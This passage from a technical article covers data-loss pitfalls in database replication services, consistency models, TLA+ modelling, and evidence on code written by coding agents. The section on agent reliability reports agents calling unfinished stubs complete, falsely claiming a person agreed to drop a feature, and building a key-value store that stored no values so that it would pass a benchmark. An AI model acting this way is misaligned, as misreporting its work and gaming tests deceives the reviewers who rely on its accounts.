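at every moment, including between any two lines of the program. The same inequality covers the 20 refused changes. *W* stops just before the first refused change, however many later ones the warehouse accepted, so saving the position of the last change in the batch pushes *C* past *W*.

Idempotent writes leave the table correct after the service repeats the 300 changes, though order 7301 may briefly go from "shipped" back to "paid" until the later change arrives again. A running total of order amounts ends up wrong, because the service adds the 300 changes to it twice.

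*Why PostgreSQL CDC Breaks in Production* (Narizhnykh, 2026) gives the safe order as reading the event, writing it, waiting for the copy to acknowledge it, and then advancing the checkpoint. The article promotes a commercial copying tool, but its argument doesn't depend on the tool. Waiting for the acknowledgement is the easiest step to miss. Some client libraries put rows in a memory buffer and return at once, so a program that calls "write" before "save" can still save the checkpoint before the rows reach the copy. Kafka's producer, for instance, can send messages without waiting for any acknowledgement, as Confluent describes. A reviewer has to find the line that waits for the copy's acknowledgement.

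Parallel writing breaks the inequality in another way. Suppose four workers each write a batch of 500 changes. The third fails, but the fourth finishes and saves its own position. The failed batch is now behind the checkpoint, so if the service crashes before the third worker retries, it loses all 500 changes. The service should save the end of the last batch before the first gap, in this case the second batch.

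The log position that the service acknowledges to PostgreSQL is a second checkpoint, though the service's author often doesn't realise it. If the code acknowledges each change on receipt, perhaps from a background timer, PostgreSQL can discard log that the service would need after a crash. The service has to write the data first, then save its checkpoint, and only then acknowledge the position.

A small error where the snapshot ends can also lose data. A user reported to Debezium that a Java program received 19,999 of 20,000 numbered rows, and that the missing one was always the first change after the snapshot. An off-by-one error in a saved position would produce this pattern, for example if two parts of the code disagree about whether the position marks the last change handled or the next one to read. Row counts would barely change, because each restart with a new snapshot would lose only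 one change.

### Databases that skip changes in their own feeds

A service can keep its own checkpoint correctly and still lose changes if the source's change feed breaks the same rule. Yugabyte's *Large rows can cause CDC to miss WAL records* describes such a fault in YugabyteDB, whose feed keeps a "safe time". The feed is supposed to have sent every change committed up to that time, so the safe time corresponds to *C*.

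The fault occurred when the feed was reading the newest segment of the log, which the database was still filling. If the segment ended with a single write of more than 4 MB, the read could return an empty batch. The feed's code treated an empty batch as the end of the log and moved the safe time forward to the present. Later reads did return the missing records, but the code discarded them because their commit times were before the safe time, so one large row could make the copy miss every record in the segment.

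Rows in an orders table are seldom as large as 4 MB, but they might be if the table stores scanned invoices. The advisory doesn't include the number of lost records or affected customers, or the time to detection. Yugabyte released the first version of its 2024.2 series on 9 December 2024, and the fault remained in that series until version 2024.2.7. It is also fixed in versions 2.20.13 and 2025.2.0. Customers who hit the fault have to upgrade, create a new stream and take a new snapshot. Yugabyte writes that this ensures that no records are missing, but customers still need to run the clean-up query to remove rows left over from missed deletes.

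Cockroach Labs reports a similar fault in CockroachDB, another distributed database. If servers were overloaded or transactions ran for several seconds, its change feed could send a checkpoint before it had sent all earlier writes, and then omit the unsent ones. The service reading the feed can't detect this from the checkpoint, which looks valid, but operators can search CockroachDB's logs for an error containing "cdc ux violation".

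### One transaction in two batches

A database transaction groups changes that must take effect together. Suppose a customer splits order 7301, worth £90, into two deliveries. In one transaction, the application deletes 7301 and inserts 7302 for £60 and 7303 for £30. If each batch holds 500 changes and the delete is the 500th, the two inserts go into the next batch. A revenue report that runs between the two batch writes is £90 short, although the source database was never in that state. If the service crashes at that point, the data warehouse stays £90 short until the service restarts.

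Large transactions make the gap longer. PostgreSQL normally sends a transaction's changes only after it commits, and Narizhnykh warns that a bulk update therefore arrives as a sudden burst. If staff archive 120,000 old orders in one statement, the service needs 240 batches, and until the last one is written, analysts see some orders archived and others not.

Splitting a transaction into batches can also lose changes permanently. When a replication slot resumes, PostgreSQL skips whole transactions that committed before the position the client has acknowledged. Suppose the agent's code labels each of the 120,000 changes with the transaction's commit position and saves that position after the first batch. If the service crashes before writing the next batch, it will skip the other 119,500 changes when it restarts. This happens even if the code writes each batch before saving the position, because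 the saved position covers the whole transaction.

Ending each batch at a transaction boundary avoids both problems when transactions are small. For a transaction of more than 500 changes, the service can load all the batches into a staging table, then apply them to the orders table and save the checkpoint in one warehouse transaction.

A pipeline that passes through Kafka may rely on Kafka's own transactions to keep the changes together. Jepsen's *Bufstream 0.1.0* (2024) found that they could fail. Jepsen is a company that tests whether databases keep their promises under faults, and it was examining Bufstream, a streaming system compatible with Kafka. It found three safety faults and two faults that stopped progress, including the loss of acknowledged writes while every server was healthy. Version 0.1.3 resolved them. Jepsen also found lost writes, reads of aborted data and torn transactions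 in Kafka's transaction protocol itself, which affected Kafka as well as Bufstream. A torn transaction is one of which only a part takes effect, and a late message can cause it:

1. A program asks Kafka to commit its first transaction and gets no answer in time.
2. It asks again, and Kafka commits the transaction.
3. The program starts a second transaction and writes half of its messages.
4. The original, delayed request arrives. Nothing in it identifies the first transaction, so Kafka commits the half-written second one.
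5. The program aborts the second transaction, but half of it has already taken effect.

The faults in Kafka's protocol were still unfixed when Jepsen published. Kafka 4.0 has since changed the protocol so that a number called the producer epoch rises with every transaction, which lets the server reject a late request. Apache Kafka's *Transaction Protocol* says that this requires the server setting `transaction.version=2` and a client of version 4.0 or later, so a service with an older client stays on the old protocol even after the servers are upgraded. Even with this change, a late commit marker sent between Kafka's servers could still end a newer transaction. Apache Kafka's *KIP-1228*, a design change the project has accepted, makes servers reject such markers.

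By default, Kafka consumers also receive messages from aborted transactions. Confluent explains that they must set their isolation level to `read_committed` to avoid this. A warehouse writer without that setting can load orders from transactions that the sending program aborted.

### Retries that hide the outcome

A write can succeed, fail, or end without an answer, as when it times out. The destination may have applied the write before the connection broke, but code that handles only success and failure has to treat the timeout as one or the other. If the service treats it as success, it may save a checkpoint for rows that never arrived, and if it treats it as failure and appends the rows again, it may duplicate them. If writes are idempotent, the service can resend the batch and leave the checkpoint unchanged until the destination confirms the write.

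A client library that retries automatically can repeat a write even when the service's own code doesn't retry. In August 2024 Jepsen traced lost updates and reads of aborted data to jetcd, the Java client for etcd, a small database that many clusters use to store their configuration. jetcd's retries could submit a transaction several times, and could make a committed transaction appear to have failed.

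The orders service could have the same problem when it saves its checkpoint. Suppose it stores the checkpoint in such a database with the condition "if the value is 8,000, set it to 8,500", so that two copies of the service can't overwrite each other's progress. The first attempt succeeds, but the reply is lost. The library retries, but the value is now 8,500, so it reports that the condition failed. If the service is written to treat this failure as a sign that another copy has taken over, it shuts down, even though no other copy exists to continue the work.

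Jepsen had earlier found related faults in the databases Aerospike and TiDB. Aerospike could report updates as definite failures after applying them, and TiDB had two automatic retry mechanisms that lost updates by blindly re-applying conflicting writes. Aerospike fixed its fault, and TiDB changed its default settings. Service code cannot detect either fault from the responses it receives, so a reviewer should look up which retries the client library performs by default and switch off those that repeat a write without checking whether the first attempt took effect. For the remaining retries, the service can read the stored value before it acts on a reported failure. If it found a checkpoint of 8,500 with its own identifier, it would know that its first attempt had worked.

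## What goes wrong in infrastructure code written by agents

Most of the data losses described so far came from software that people wrote, much of it before coding agents existed. There is less evidence about code written by agents, and it is newer and varies in quality. The most alarming case is a database built with AI.

### Ninety-six issues in ParticleDB

ParticleDB combines SQL tables, a key-value store and vector search in one program. Its maker, Orkes, paid Jepsen to test it. *ParticleDB 1.1.4* (Kingsbury, 2026) reported 96 issues in versions 1.1.4 to 1.1.18.11.rc-22. Some were ordinary, such as crashes, deadlocks and data loss, but others were strange. Dropped tables came back in distorted forms, strings turned into integers, and some rows were partly invisible and impossible to delete. A service that copied orders into such a database could send every delete correctly and still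 leave rows behind, and a reviewer would find nothing wrong in the service's code.

Most of the issues appeared with one server, one client and no faults, so the maker's own tests could probably have caught many of them. Losing a replication slot, by contrast, requires a failover.

In the last version Jepsen tested, all but ten issues appeared resolved, but the remaining ones were serious. The default mode, `occ`, is supposed to detect conflicts between transactions when they commit, but it still lost committed writes during normal operation. The strongest mode, `serializable`, still allowed lost updates, in which two transactions read the same order, both change it, and the second write erases the first. Orkes has since released version 1.1.19-rc.13 and says it resolves everything left, but Jepsen's published results don't cover that version. They also cover only a single server, because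 the builds Orkes supplied did not include replication.

The documentation was unreliable too. Orkes advertised a formal proof in TLA+, a language for describing and checking designs, but had no specification to show during the tests. One page described the `sync` mode of writing to disk as more durable than `groupsync`, while an internal guide called the two equally durable. ParticleDB sometimes accepted a client's request for a particular isolation level, which sets how strictly a database separates concurrent transactions, and then ignored it without returning an error.

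When Jepsen announced the report, it called ParticleDB a database "built for and with AI" but gave no figure for how much of the code AI wrote. The phrase could cover anything from a few generated tests to the whole engine. Orkes also refactored the database heavily before the tests, which would produce new bugs whether people or agents wrote the changes. The 96 issues therefore show what a database built with AI can look like when it reaches users, but they don't measure the quality of agents' code.

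Conductor, an older Orkes product that runs business processes, is a partial comparison. Netflix originally built it and released its source code in 2016. Kingsbury (2026), in *Orkes Conductor 5.3.2*, found far fewer problems there, but three were as bad as a lost order. Conductor could permanently abandon a process, lose it, or mark it as completed although its tasks had never run. Orkes fixed all three in version 5.5.6.

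### Failures that leave no trace in the logs

After a failure, engineers usually check the service's logs first. *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether services written by agents log failures.

The researchers prepared 200 specifications for microservice systems, which are applications split into small programs that call one another over a network. Agents running GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash built a system from each specification. The researchers deployed the systems on a cluster, sent them steady traffic and deliberately caused 13 kinds of fault, such as killing the database, slowing the message queue, corrupting network packets and shifting the clock. They planned 1,615 faults for each model's systems. They counted a fault as visible only if the logs contained explicit evidence of it, such as a refused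 database connection. A routine request line or status code did not count.

| Model | Systems that ran | Faults visible in the logs | Same, counting only systems that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 151 of 200 | 4.95% | 6.56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 154 of 200 | 6.32% | 8.28% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 136 of 200 | 13.99% | 20.62% |

Across the three models, killing the database left a visible sign in 32 of 420 cases, and stopping the queue left one in 15 of 198. Failures of another service that the system called were visible most often, in 14 of 51 cases. The systems wrote plenty of logs, but during one injected fault, a service kept recording requests and normal success codes.

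The researchers then drew up guidance from about 200 code changes that experienced engineers had made after production failures, and instructed the agent to record details such as timeouts, retry counts and the cause of each exception. GPT-5.5 improved from 4.95% to 13.62%, but Claude Opus 4.8 rose only from 6.32% to 7.31% and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 13.99% to 16.53%. Asking for good error logging in the prompt is therefore weak assurance that the code has it.

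Tao and colleagues removed the logging from 1,223 pieces of human-written code and asked agents to restore it. The agents were better at finding where a log statement belonged than at choosing what it should record. When the prompt explicitly asked for better logging, they wrote 4.9 statements per piece of code instead of 2.1, but a smaller share of what they recorded matched the original.

The percentages probably understate what an engineer could learn from these logs. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that matching against a list of expected evidence can miss valid signals. Some faults may also have caused no failure, since a system that tolerates a slow cache would have little to log. The larger limitation is that they did not test human-written systems under the same 13 faults. Logs from human-written systems can also fail to show the cause of an outage, but how often they would do so under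 these faults is unknown.

### Agents' programs against people's

Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, did make that comparison, though for a different kind of software. They had Claude Opus 4.8 write new C versions of ten standard Linux utilities, including the search tool `grep`, the build tool `make` and the shell `dash`. The agents worked from the user manuals and could not read or run the originals, though the model may have seen their source code in training. They turned each manual into a checklist and tests, designed the program, wrote it, and audited it for missing features and security faults, while a person settled ambiguities.

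The researchers then fuzz tested both sets of programs, running them on many random or slightly altered inputs to provoke failures. The AI versions were typically as reliable as the latest human-written ones, and often more so. They had fewer memory errors, such as buffer overflows, but more hangs, such as infinite loops. A hang is one of the better failures for a replication service to have, because it shows up on the lag monitor.

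This kind of fuzz testing detects crashes and hangs, though, not wrong output. A copying program that skipped every hundredth row and exited normally would pass. The study is good evidence that a careful process can make agents' code robust against strange input, but weak evidence that the code handles data correctly.

The account of how the agents worked is more relevant to silent errors. Agents reported features as complete when they had written only a stub. They also falsely claimed that someone had agreed to leave a feature out. Their version of `less`, a program for reading text files, accepted eleven command-line options that had no effect. These options got through four rounds of audit and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, because some tests checked only that the program accepted an option.

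The agents' `make` passed all of its own tests and more than 20 audits, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers discovered this when they used it on the Linux kernel and 17 other packages, and repairs took about another week. The conference report *HPTS 2026 (Day 1)* (muratbuffalo, 2026) describes a more extreme case, a key-value store that stored no values because the agent had noticed that the benchmark's values could be recomputed from their keys.

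Large inputs can expose errors that short tests miss. The agents' version of `ptx`, which builds indexes of text, took time proportional to the square of the input size, while the original takes time proportional to the input size. If an agent compared a source table with its copy using a similarly quadratic algorithm, the check would finish instantly on 100 test orders but need about 100 trillion comparisons on 10 million orders.

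### What surveys and review data add

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 126 studies, and an updated version covers work up to June 2026. The studies most often reported functional bugs, where the code does the wrong thing, and stability bugs. The review attributes a substantial share of the bugs to hallucination, in which a model invents something, such as a nonexistent function.

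These frequencies need care because they reflect what researchers chose to look for, and the studies go back to 2020, when the tools mostly completed single lines or short functions. Gao and colleagues describe a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers that is more useful to a reviewer. Respondents found most bugs in generated code easy to identify. The hard ones were misunderstandings of the task, unconfirmed assumptions, and omitted edge cases, and these resembled the mistakes that developers make themselves. The difficult parts of replication, such as what happens to a delete during a restart, are mostly edge cases of this sort.

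CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, has published the most quoted comparison of agents and people on real projects. Its figures appear in Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, an article that CodeRabbit sponsored. The company scanned 470 public repositories, sorted pull requests (proposed code changes) into AI-assisted and human ones, and counted 1.7 times as many bugs in the AI-assisted group. Logic and correctness errors were 75% more common in that group, at 194 per hundred pull requests. Concurrency and dependency mistakes, including operations in the wrong order, were twice as likely.

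CodeRabbit sells a remedy for buggy code, so it has an interest in finding that AI code is buggy. It identified AI's involvement from traces such as commit messages, so the human group may contain AI code that left no trace. The article also warns that agents make it easy to submit very large changes. A count per pull request makes larger changes look worse even if each line is just as good, so part of the 1.7 could come from size alone.

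According to the article, AI pull requests were almost twice as likely to check for errors and exceptions. This claim appears in a list of AI's weaknesses, so a word such as "fail" may be missing. As printed, it doesn't support the common belief that agents neglect error handling.

### Habits that cost a replication service its data

Neither the logging study nor the fuzz tests measured how often agents write the kinds of code below, and people write them too. These patterns are worth checking for in review because each one silently produces missing or wrong rows instead of a failure that somebody would have noticed.

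**Errors caught and ignored.** Suppose the agent wants one bad row not to stop the whole service, and writes this:

```python
for change in batch:
    try:
        warehouse.apply(change)
    except Exception as error:
        log.warning("skipping change: %s", error)
save_checkpoint(batch[-1].position)
```

The `except Exception` clause handles an order with an overlong note as intended, but it also catches a refused connection. If the warehouse is down for half an hour in which customers place 600 orders, staff change 900 and the source deletes 40, the loop skips all 1,540 changes and moves the checkpoint past them. The lag monitor shows little lag throughout, because skipping a change is faster than writing it.

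This habit is the most damaging because it can hide almost any other fault in the service. The code should set aside only changes whose errors concern a single row, and let every other error stop the batch before the checkpoint moves. A reviewer can find possible cases quickly by searching for `except` and its equivalents in other languages, then checking what happens to the checkpoint after each one.

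Sometimes the code handles an error but leaves the program in a bad state. The agents' version of `dash` recovered from a syntax error by jumping past the lines that reset the parser, so the shell processed the same input forever. In the orders service, the equivalent is code that empties the list of pending changes just before writing them. When the write fails, the list is already empty when the code retries, so the retry writes nothing and succeeds.

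**Defaults in place of missing data.** An agent may guard against missing fields like this:

```python
row = event["after"] or event["before"]
warehouse.upsert(
    order_id=row["order_id"],
    status=row.get("status") or "new",
    note=row.get("note") or "",
)
```

In a change event, `after` holds the row's new contents and `before` its old ones. A delete has no new contents, so the first line falls back to the old ones, which by default contain only the order number. The upsert (an insert, or an update if the row exists) then fills in the other columns. So when the shop deletes order 7301, the warehouse keeps it and sets its status to "new". No exception occurs, and the log shows a successful write.

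The same code can also erase data during an ordinary update. PostgreSQL stores large values, roughly those above 2 kilobytes, outside the main row, and its change stream normally omits such a value if the update did not change it. If an order has a long customer note, changing the order's status from "paid" to "shipped" produces an event without the note, and the service overwrites the note in the warehouse with an empty string. Short notes are unaffected, so a test with short notes passes. The code has to distinguish an absent field from an empty one, and leave the warehouse's value alone when the field is absent.

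The same confusion appeared in a small database engine modelled on SQLite, which kiankyars (2026) had Claude, Codex and Gemini build in about 19,000 lines of Rust. The engine passed 282 tests that the AI wrote, but a commenter on the post *building sqlite with a small swarm* pointed out that joining a missing value to the word "hello" returned "NULLhello", where SQL should return a missing value. A copy with this fault would contain the text "NULL" in place of an absent value, so a query for orders with no delivery date would no longer find them.

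**Only the successful path handled.** Consider how the service decides whether it needs a snapshot:

```python
if warehouse.count("orders") == 0:
    take_snapshot()
stream_changes()
```

Taking a snapshot only when the destination table is empty works on a first run without interruptions. But if the service crashes after copying 9.95 million of 10 million rows, the restarted service finds a table that isn't empty, skips the snapshot and goes straight to streaming. The 50,000 missing orders are 0.5% of the table, too few to trigger an alarm set at 1%. Later updates restore some of them, but finished orders stay missing. The service should explicitly record when the snapshot is complete, as Debezium does, and rely only on that record.

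To find such gaps, a reviewer can go through the code line by line and ask what the service would do on restart if it died at that point. This is slow, but only the lines that write something matter, and a copying service often has just a few dozen of them.

**Settings that do nothing.** ParticleDB's ignored isolation levels and the eleven dead options in `less` are both examples of this fault. In the orders service, it could be a line in the configuration file, `propagate_deletes: true`, that the program reads and validates but never uses. A reviewer who sees the line will assume that the service handles deletes. Running the service again with the setting off will show whether it works, because a working setting must change the result.

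### Whether agents do worse than people

The evidence doesn't settle whether agents write worse code than people. Shafique and colleagues ran the only like-for-like comparison above. The agents' programs matched or beat the human-written ones, but the process was demanding and the measure ignored wrong output. CodeRabbit's figures favour people but have the weaknesses already described. The ParticleDB report and the logging study have no human control.

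Databases that people wrote also fail Jepsen's tests. The Dgraph and Redis-Raft results below come from tests Jepsen ran years before coding agents were in use. The MariaDB Galera Cluster result is recent (Jepsen, 2026), but that database's design is also much older than the agents.

| Software | Year of report | Some of what Jepsen found |
|---|---|---|
| Dgraph 1.0.2 | 2018 | Lost and corrupted records, even in healthy clusters |
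| Redis-Raft (early builds) | 2020 | 21 issues, including total data loss on any failover |
| RavenDB 6.0.2 | 2024 | Lost updates on a healthy single server |
| MariaDB Galera Cluster 12.1.2 | 2026 | Lost updates without faults, and lost committed transactions after crashes |
| ParticleDB 1.1.4 | 2026 | 96 issues, including lost committed writes in normal operation |

Losing data on a healthy server therefore doesn't distinguish ParticleDB from its predecessors. Its 96 issues are far more than the 21 in Redis-Raft, but the counts depend on how much each product does and how long the testers looked. In its 2025 report on TigerBeetle, a database for financial transactions, Jepsen found only two errors that affected the correctness of results. Careful and careless projects already differ widely when people write the code.

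Any account of what agents get wrong would soon be out of date. In *Building A Distributed SQL Database in 30 Days with AI*, the developer kellabyte describes two attempts with Claude Code that failed when servers joined or left the cluster and when data had to move between them. A third attempt, with OpenAI's Codex 5.2 and then 5.3, got much further. The developer had the practice of two attempts by then, so the change of models may not explain all of the improvement.

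Noqta (2026) reported that by July 2026 eight agents had produced most of pgrust, a rewrite of PostgreSQL in 450,000 lines of Rust, and that it passed all 46,066 queries in PostgreSQL's regression suite. The small SQLite-like engine did far worse on tests its agents had not written, passing 64 queries and failing most of a file of more than 1,000, largely because it did not support the syntax. But PostgreSQL's regression suite mainly checks the answers to queries. PostgreSQL has separate tests for crash recovery and replication, the behaviour that a copy of the orders table depends on.

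A person who writes a replication service usually knows why the checkpoint is saved where it is, and can answer questions about it a year later. Tao and colleagues use the term "knowledge debt" for what happens when developers have to maintain generated code whose behaviour they don't fully understand. The developers can ask the agent to explain the code, and its answer will probably sound reasonable. But agents in the Linux study described unfinished features as complete, so a reviewer has to check the answer against what the service does.

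## Writing down what the copy must guarantee, and checking the design

If a shop asks an agent to "keep the warehouse in step with the orders table", the instruction doesn't specify whether a report may be an hour old, whether it may include half of a transaction, or how soon a deleted order must disappear. The agent will make these choices itself, perhaps without mentioning them, and its tests will follow them. A reviewer needs the answers written down first, precisely enough for a program to check.

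### Which results a reader may see

Let *S*(*p*) be the source's orders table after every transaction committed up to log position *p*, and let *S*(*p*)[*k*] be the state of order *k* in that table, which may be "absent". Let "copy" be the warehouse's table at the moment of a read. A consistency model specifies exactly which results reads may return, given the writes that took place. The examples below use two changes to order 7301. One changes its status from "paid" to "shipped". The other is the split from earlier, in which one transaction replaces the £90 order with 7302 (£60) and 7303 (£30).

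| Model | Rule | A result it allows | A result it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual convergence | If the log ends at position *e*, then from some moment on copy = *S*(*e*) | 7301 goes from "shipped" back to "paid" for an hour | A deleted order stays for good |
| Per-row order | Each order *k* has a position *p* that never decreases, and copy[*k*] = *S*(*p*)[*k*] | 7301, 7302 and 7303 appear together, worth £180 | 7301 goes from "shipped" back to "paid" |
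| Past state of the source | The whole table has one position *p* that never decreases, and copy = *S*(*p*) | A report is an hour old | A report includes half of the split |
| Snapshot isolation | Each transaction reads one committed snapshot, and aborts if another has since committed a write to a row it also wrote | Two employees each cancel one of 7302 and 7303 after checking that the other is open | Two employees edit 7301's note at once, and the second erases the first's text |
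| Serializability | Results match some order in which the transactions run one at a time | A report omits an order placed a minute earlier | The two employees' cancellations both succeed |
| Linearizability | Each operation takes effect at one instant between its start and its end | A read during the shipping update returns either status | A read returns "paid" after the database has confirmed "shipped" |

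Eventual convergence is hard to test because it applies only once the source stops changing, which a shop's database never does. Even if the source did stop, a copy that doesn't match it might still catch up later. Per-row order and the past-state rule don't require the copy to keep up, so a copy that stopped updating last year satisfies both. All three become useful with a deadline, such as requiring the copy to include every change within 15 minutes of its commit.

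The past-state rule is the strongest guarantee that a service reading the change log can normally provide. To make the copy linearizable, the source would have to wait until the warehouse had each order before confirming it. Jepsen notes that a linearizable system cannot stay fully available when the network splits, so the shop would have to stop taking orders whenever it lost contact with the warehouse.

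Snapshot isolation, serializability and linearizability describe operations on one database, and they matter at both the source and the destination. Suppose a revenue report runs two queries, and the service writes a batch between them. Each query reads a valid past state of the source, but the two totals disagree. Running both queries in one snapshot-isolated transaction prevents this.

The two cancellations are an example of write skew. Each employee's transaction read an order that the other transaction then changed, so each would have to run before the other, which is impossible if they run one at a time. Antithesis' *A distributed systems reliability glossary* calls this relation a "read-write dependency". Snapshot isolation allows this cycle of dependencies, but serializability forbids all such cycles.

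Snapshot isolation also doesn't guarantee fresh data. According to Jepsen's *Snapshot Isolation*, a database could return the empty state for every read and still comply, though most implementations don't behave this way. Vendors define the term differently. Every serializable system is also snapshot isolated under the relaxed definition that Jepsen uses, but under a stricter one, where each transaction sees everything committed before it began, neither serializability nor snapshot isolation implies the other. Buyers have to ask which definition a product follows.

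### Rules for the orders service

An invariant is a statement that must always be true, or must be true at every moment of a stated kind. The orders service needs four rules, of which the first three are invariants and the fourth sets a deadline. In these rules, *C* is the checkpoint.

| Rule | Formula | When a check is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Whole table | copy = *S*(*C*) | Any read that fetches *C* and the rows in one transaction |
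| Each row | For every order *k* there is a position *q* ≥ *C* with copy[*k*] = *S*(*q*)[*k*] | Any read that fetches *C* first and the rows afterwards |
| Deletes | If the source deleted order *k* at or before *C*, then *k* is not in the copy | Any read that fetches *C* first and the rows afterwards |
| Progress | *C* reaches every log position within 15 minutes of its commit | 15 minutes after the commit |

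The whole-table rule holds only if the service writes the rows and the checkpoint in one warehouse transaction. If the service saves the checkpoint after the rows, every batch briefly breaks the rule, because the warehouse holds more than *S*(*C*) until the checkpoint is saved. The each-row rule allows this because it applies the earlier checkpoint inequality to single orders, so rows may be ahead of the checkpoint but never behind it.

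If the checker reads the rows before *C* in the each-row check, the checkpoint may have advanced by the time it reads *C*, and it may falsely report as missing a change that arrived between the two reads.

The rule for deletes follows from the each-row rule if the shop never reuses an order number. Stating it separately is still useful because checking it requires only a list of deleted order numbers. The rule isn't enough by itself, since an empty warehouse would also satisfy it.

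The rules for table contents apply only after the service records that the first snapshot is complete, because the warehouse is still filling up until then. *S*(*p*) exists only at the end of a transaction, so there is no source table to compare with if the service saves a checkpoint halfway through a 120,000-row update.

The service sets aside changes that are permanently rejected. The orders they belong to also break the each-row rule, so the rule has to exempt those orders by number.

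### A model of one order

Rules like these apply to a design before anyone writes code. Orkes advertised its proof of ParticleDB as written in TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of variables, their starting values and the actions that may change them. The model below covers one order, whose log holds three changes. Change 1 inserts the order as "paid", change 2 marks it "shipped", and change 3 deletes it. Any change may reach the warehouse at any time and any number of times, because networks delay requests and services repeat them.

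```
EXTENDS Integers
VARIABLES row, ver, top

Value(p) == IF p = 1 THEN "paid"
            ELSE IF p = 2 THEN "shipped" ELSE "absent"

Init == row = "absent" /\ ver = 0 /\ top = 0

Apply(p) == /\ p > ver
            /\ row' = Value(p)
            /\ ver' = p
            /\ top' = IF p > top THEN p ELSE top

Discard == /\ ver = 3
           /\ ver' = 0
           /\ UNCHANGED <<row, top>>

Next == (\E p \in 1..3 : Apply(p)) \/ Discard

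RowRule == row = Value(top)
```

The symbol `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", `\E` means "there is", and a prime marks a variable's value after the step. An analyst sees `row`. The warehouse stores `ver`, the log position of the last change it applied to the order, and `Apply` accepts a change only if it is newer than `ver`. After the delete, the row is gone but `ver` stays at 3. This remaining value is the tombstone, and `Discard` removes it. The variable `top` exists only in the model and holds the latest change that the warehouse has ever applied. The invariant `RowRule` expresses per-row order.

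The design looks careful, because it compares versions before every write. Suppose the service discards tombstones after 24 hours, as Kafka does by default, and order 7301 has this week:

| When | What happens | `row` | `ver` | `top` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The service inserts the order | "paid" | 1 | 1 |
| Monday 15:00 | The warehouse rejects the shipping update because its note is too long, and the service stores the update in a separate table | "paid" | 1 | 1 |
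| Tuesday 11:00 | The service applies the delete | "absent" | 3 | 3 |
| Wednesday 11:00 | The service discards the tombstone | "absent" | 0 | 3 |
| Friday 16:00 | An engineer widens the column and replays the stored update | "shipped" | 2 | 3 |

On Friday the version check compares 2 with 0 and accepts the update. `RowRule` requires "absent", but the warehouse now contains a shipped order that the shop deleted three days earlier. Order 7301 no longer exists in the source, so no later event will remove it from the warehouse. A retry that arrives after the tombstone is gone would have the same effect.

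TLC, the model checker for TLA+, tries every possible sequence of actions and reports any that breaks the invariant. This model has only seven reachable states, and two of them break `RowRule`. The shortest sequence that breaks it has three steps: the delete, the discard, and either of the older changes.

### Version numbers and how long to keep tombstones

Part of the fix is to store a version with every row and compare it inside the write statement. If the code reads the version first and writes later, another worker can change the row in between.

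```sql
MERGE INTO warehouse.orders AS w
USING batch AS b ON w.order_id = b.order_id
WHEN MATCHED AND b.version > w.version THEN
  UPDATE SET status = b.status, deleted = b.deleted, version = b.version
WHEN NOT MATCHED THEN
  INSERT (order_id, status, deleted, version)
  VALUES (b.order_id, b.status, b.deleted, b.version);
```

The version combines the change's commit position in the log with its place within the transaction, because all changes in a transaction share one commit position. A delete sets `deleted` to true, and analysts read the table through a view that hides deleted rows. Apart from that flag, a deleted row should keep only the order number and version, because the shop may have deleted the order to remove a customer's data.

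Version numbers were already in use during the failed week, so the design also needs a rule for discarding tombstones. A tombstone is safe to discard only when no change older than the delete can still arrive. A time limit works if it exceeds the longest possible delay, but nobody can guarantee how long a rejected change will wait for an engineer. This shop can simply keep tombstones for a very long time. At 80 deletes an hour, a year of tombstones is 700,800 small rows, about 7% of the table.

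A stricter design stores a number, the floor, and rejects every change at or below it. The service can then discard all tombstones up to the floor. In the model, `Apply` gains the condition `p > floor` and `Discard` sets the floor to 3. With these additions, no reachable state breaks `RowRule`. The replay on Friday would then fail, and the engineer would have to repair the order from the source.

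The floor must never exceed the checkpoint, but the model above cannot show this because it has only one order, so a floor of 3 blocks only stale changes. If there were a second order, the service might set the floor to 3 while that order's insert, at position 2, is still on its way, and the warehouse would reject the insert. A useful model of the fix therefore needs at least two orders, a checkpoint and a crash.

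### Checking small cases and proving all of them

TLC checks only the model sizes it is given. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that MongoDB's model checking had missed. The specification let one transaction use two routers that read the data as of different times, which violated snapshot isolation. The model checker had only been run with one router. An agent found the flaw while the researchers were preparing the specification for a proof.

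A proof covers every size at once, but it needs an inductive invariant, one that is true at the start and that no action can break. In the model without `Discard`, where tombstones stay forever, `RowRule` is true but not inductive. It allows a state in which `row` is "absent", `top` is 3 and `ver` is 0, and from that state `Apply(2)` breaks the rule. That state never occurs, and adding the condition `ver = top` excludes it. Any change that the warehouse accepts is then newer than `top`, however long the log is, so after the step `row` holds that change's value and `ver` and `top` both equal its position.

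Neither method examines the running code. Engineers at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, modelled a message queue called Courier before building it. *How we use formal modeling, lightweight simulations, and chaos testing* (Parthiban, Nalla and Wat-Kim, 2024) reports that TLC searched 5,515,710 distinct states without finding a lost message. When the engineers compared their implementation with the model, they still found several bugs, including a class of conflicts in the underlying database that the model had left out. The property they checked compared total numbers of messages, so, as with row counts, a message counted twice could hide a lost one. A rule about each message would be safer.

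### What agents can now prove

Finding inductive invariants used to take scarce experts a long time. Cheng and colleagues measured how well agents can do this with TLAPS, the proof system for TLA+. They collected 265 properties from 95 specifications of real systems and protocols, and tested four OpenAI models on the 70 hardest. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 (44.3%), counting a property as proved if any of three attempts succeeded. In *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), a post on the Metadata blog, co-author Murat Demirbas writes that the researchers had removed classic protocols such as Paxos from the test because agents already prove them.

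The unproved properties include the ones closest to replication. For etcd, which keeps its servers in step by copying a log, GPT-6.1 Sol proved that two servers never lead in the same numbered term and that their logs match. It did not prove that committed entries survive, or that the servers agree on which entries are committed. Cheng and colleagues also had agents prove every listed property of three write-ahead log designs that had no earlier proofs. All of these proofs are about specifications, so they don't cover a program that departs from its specification.

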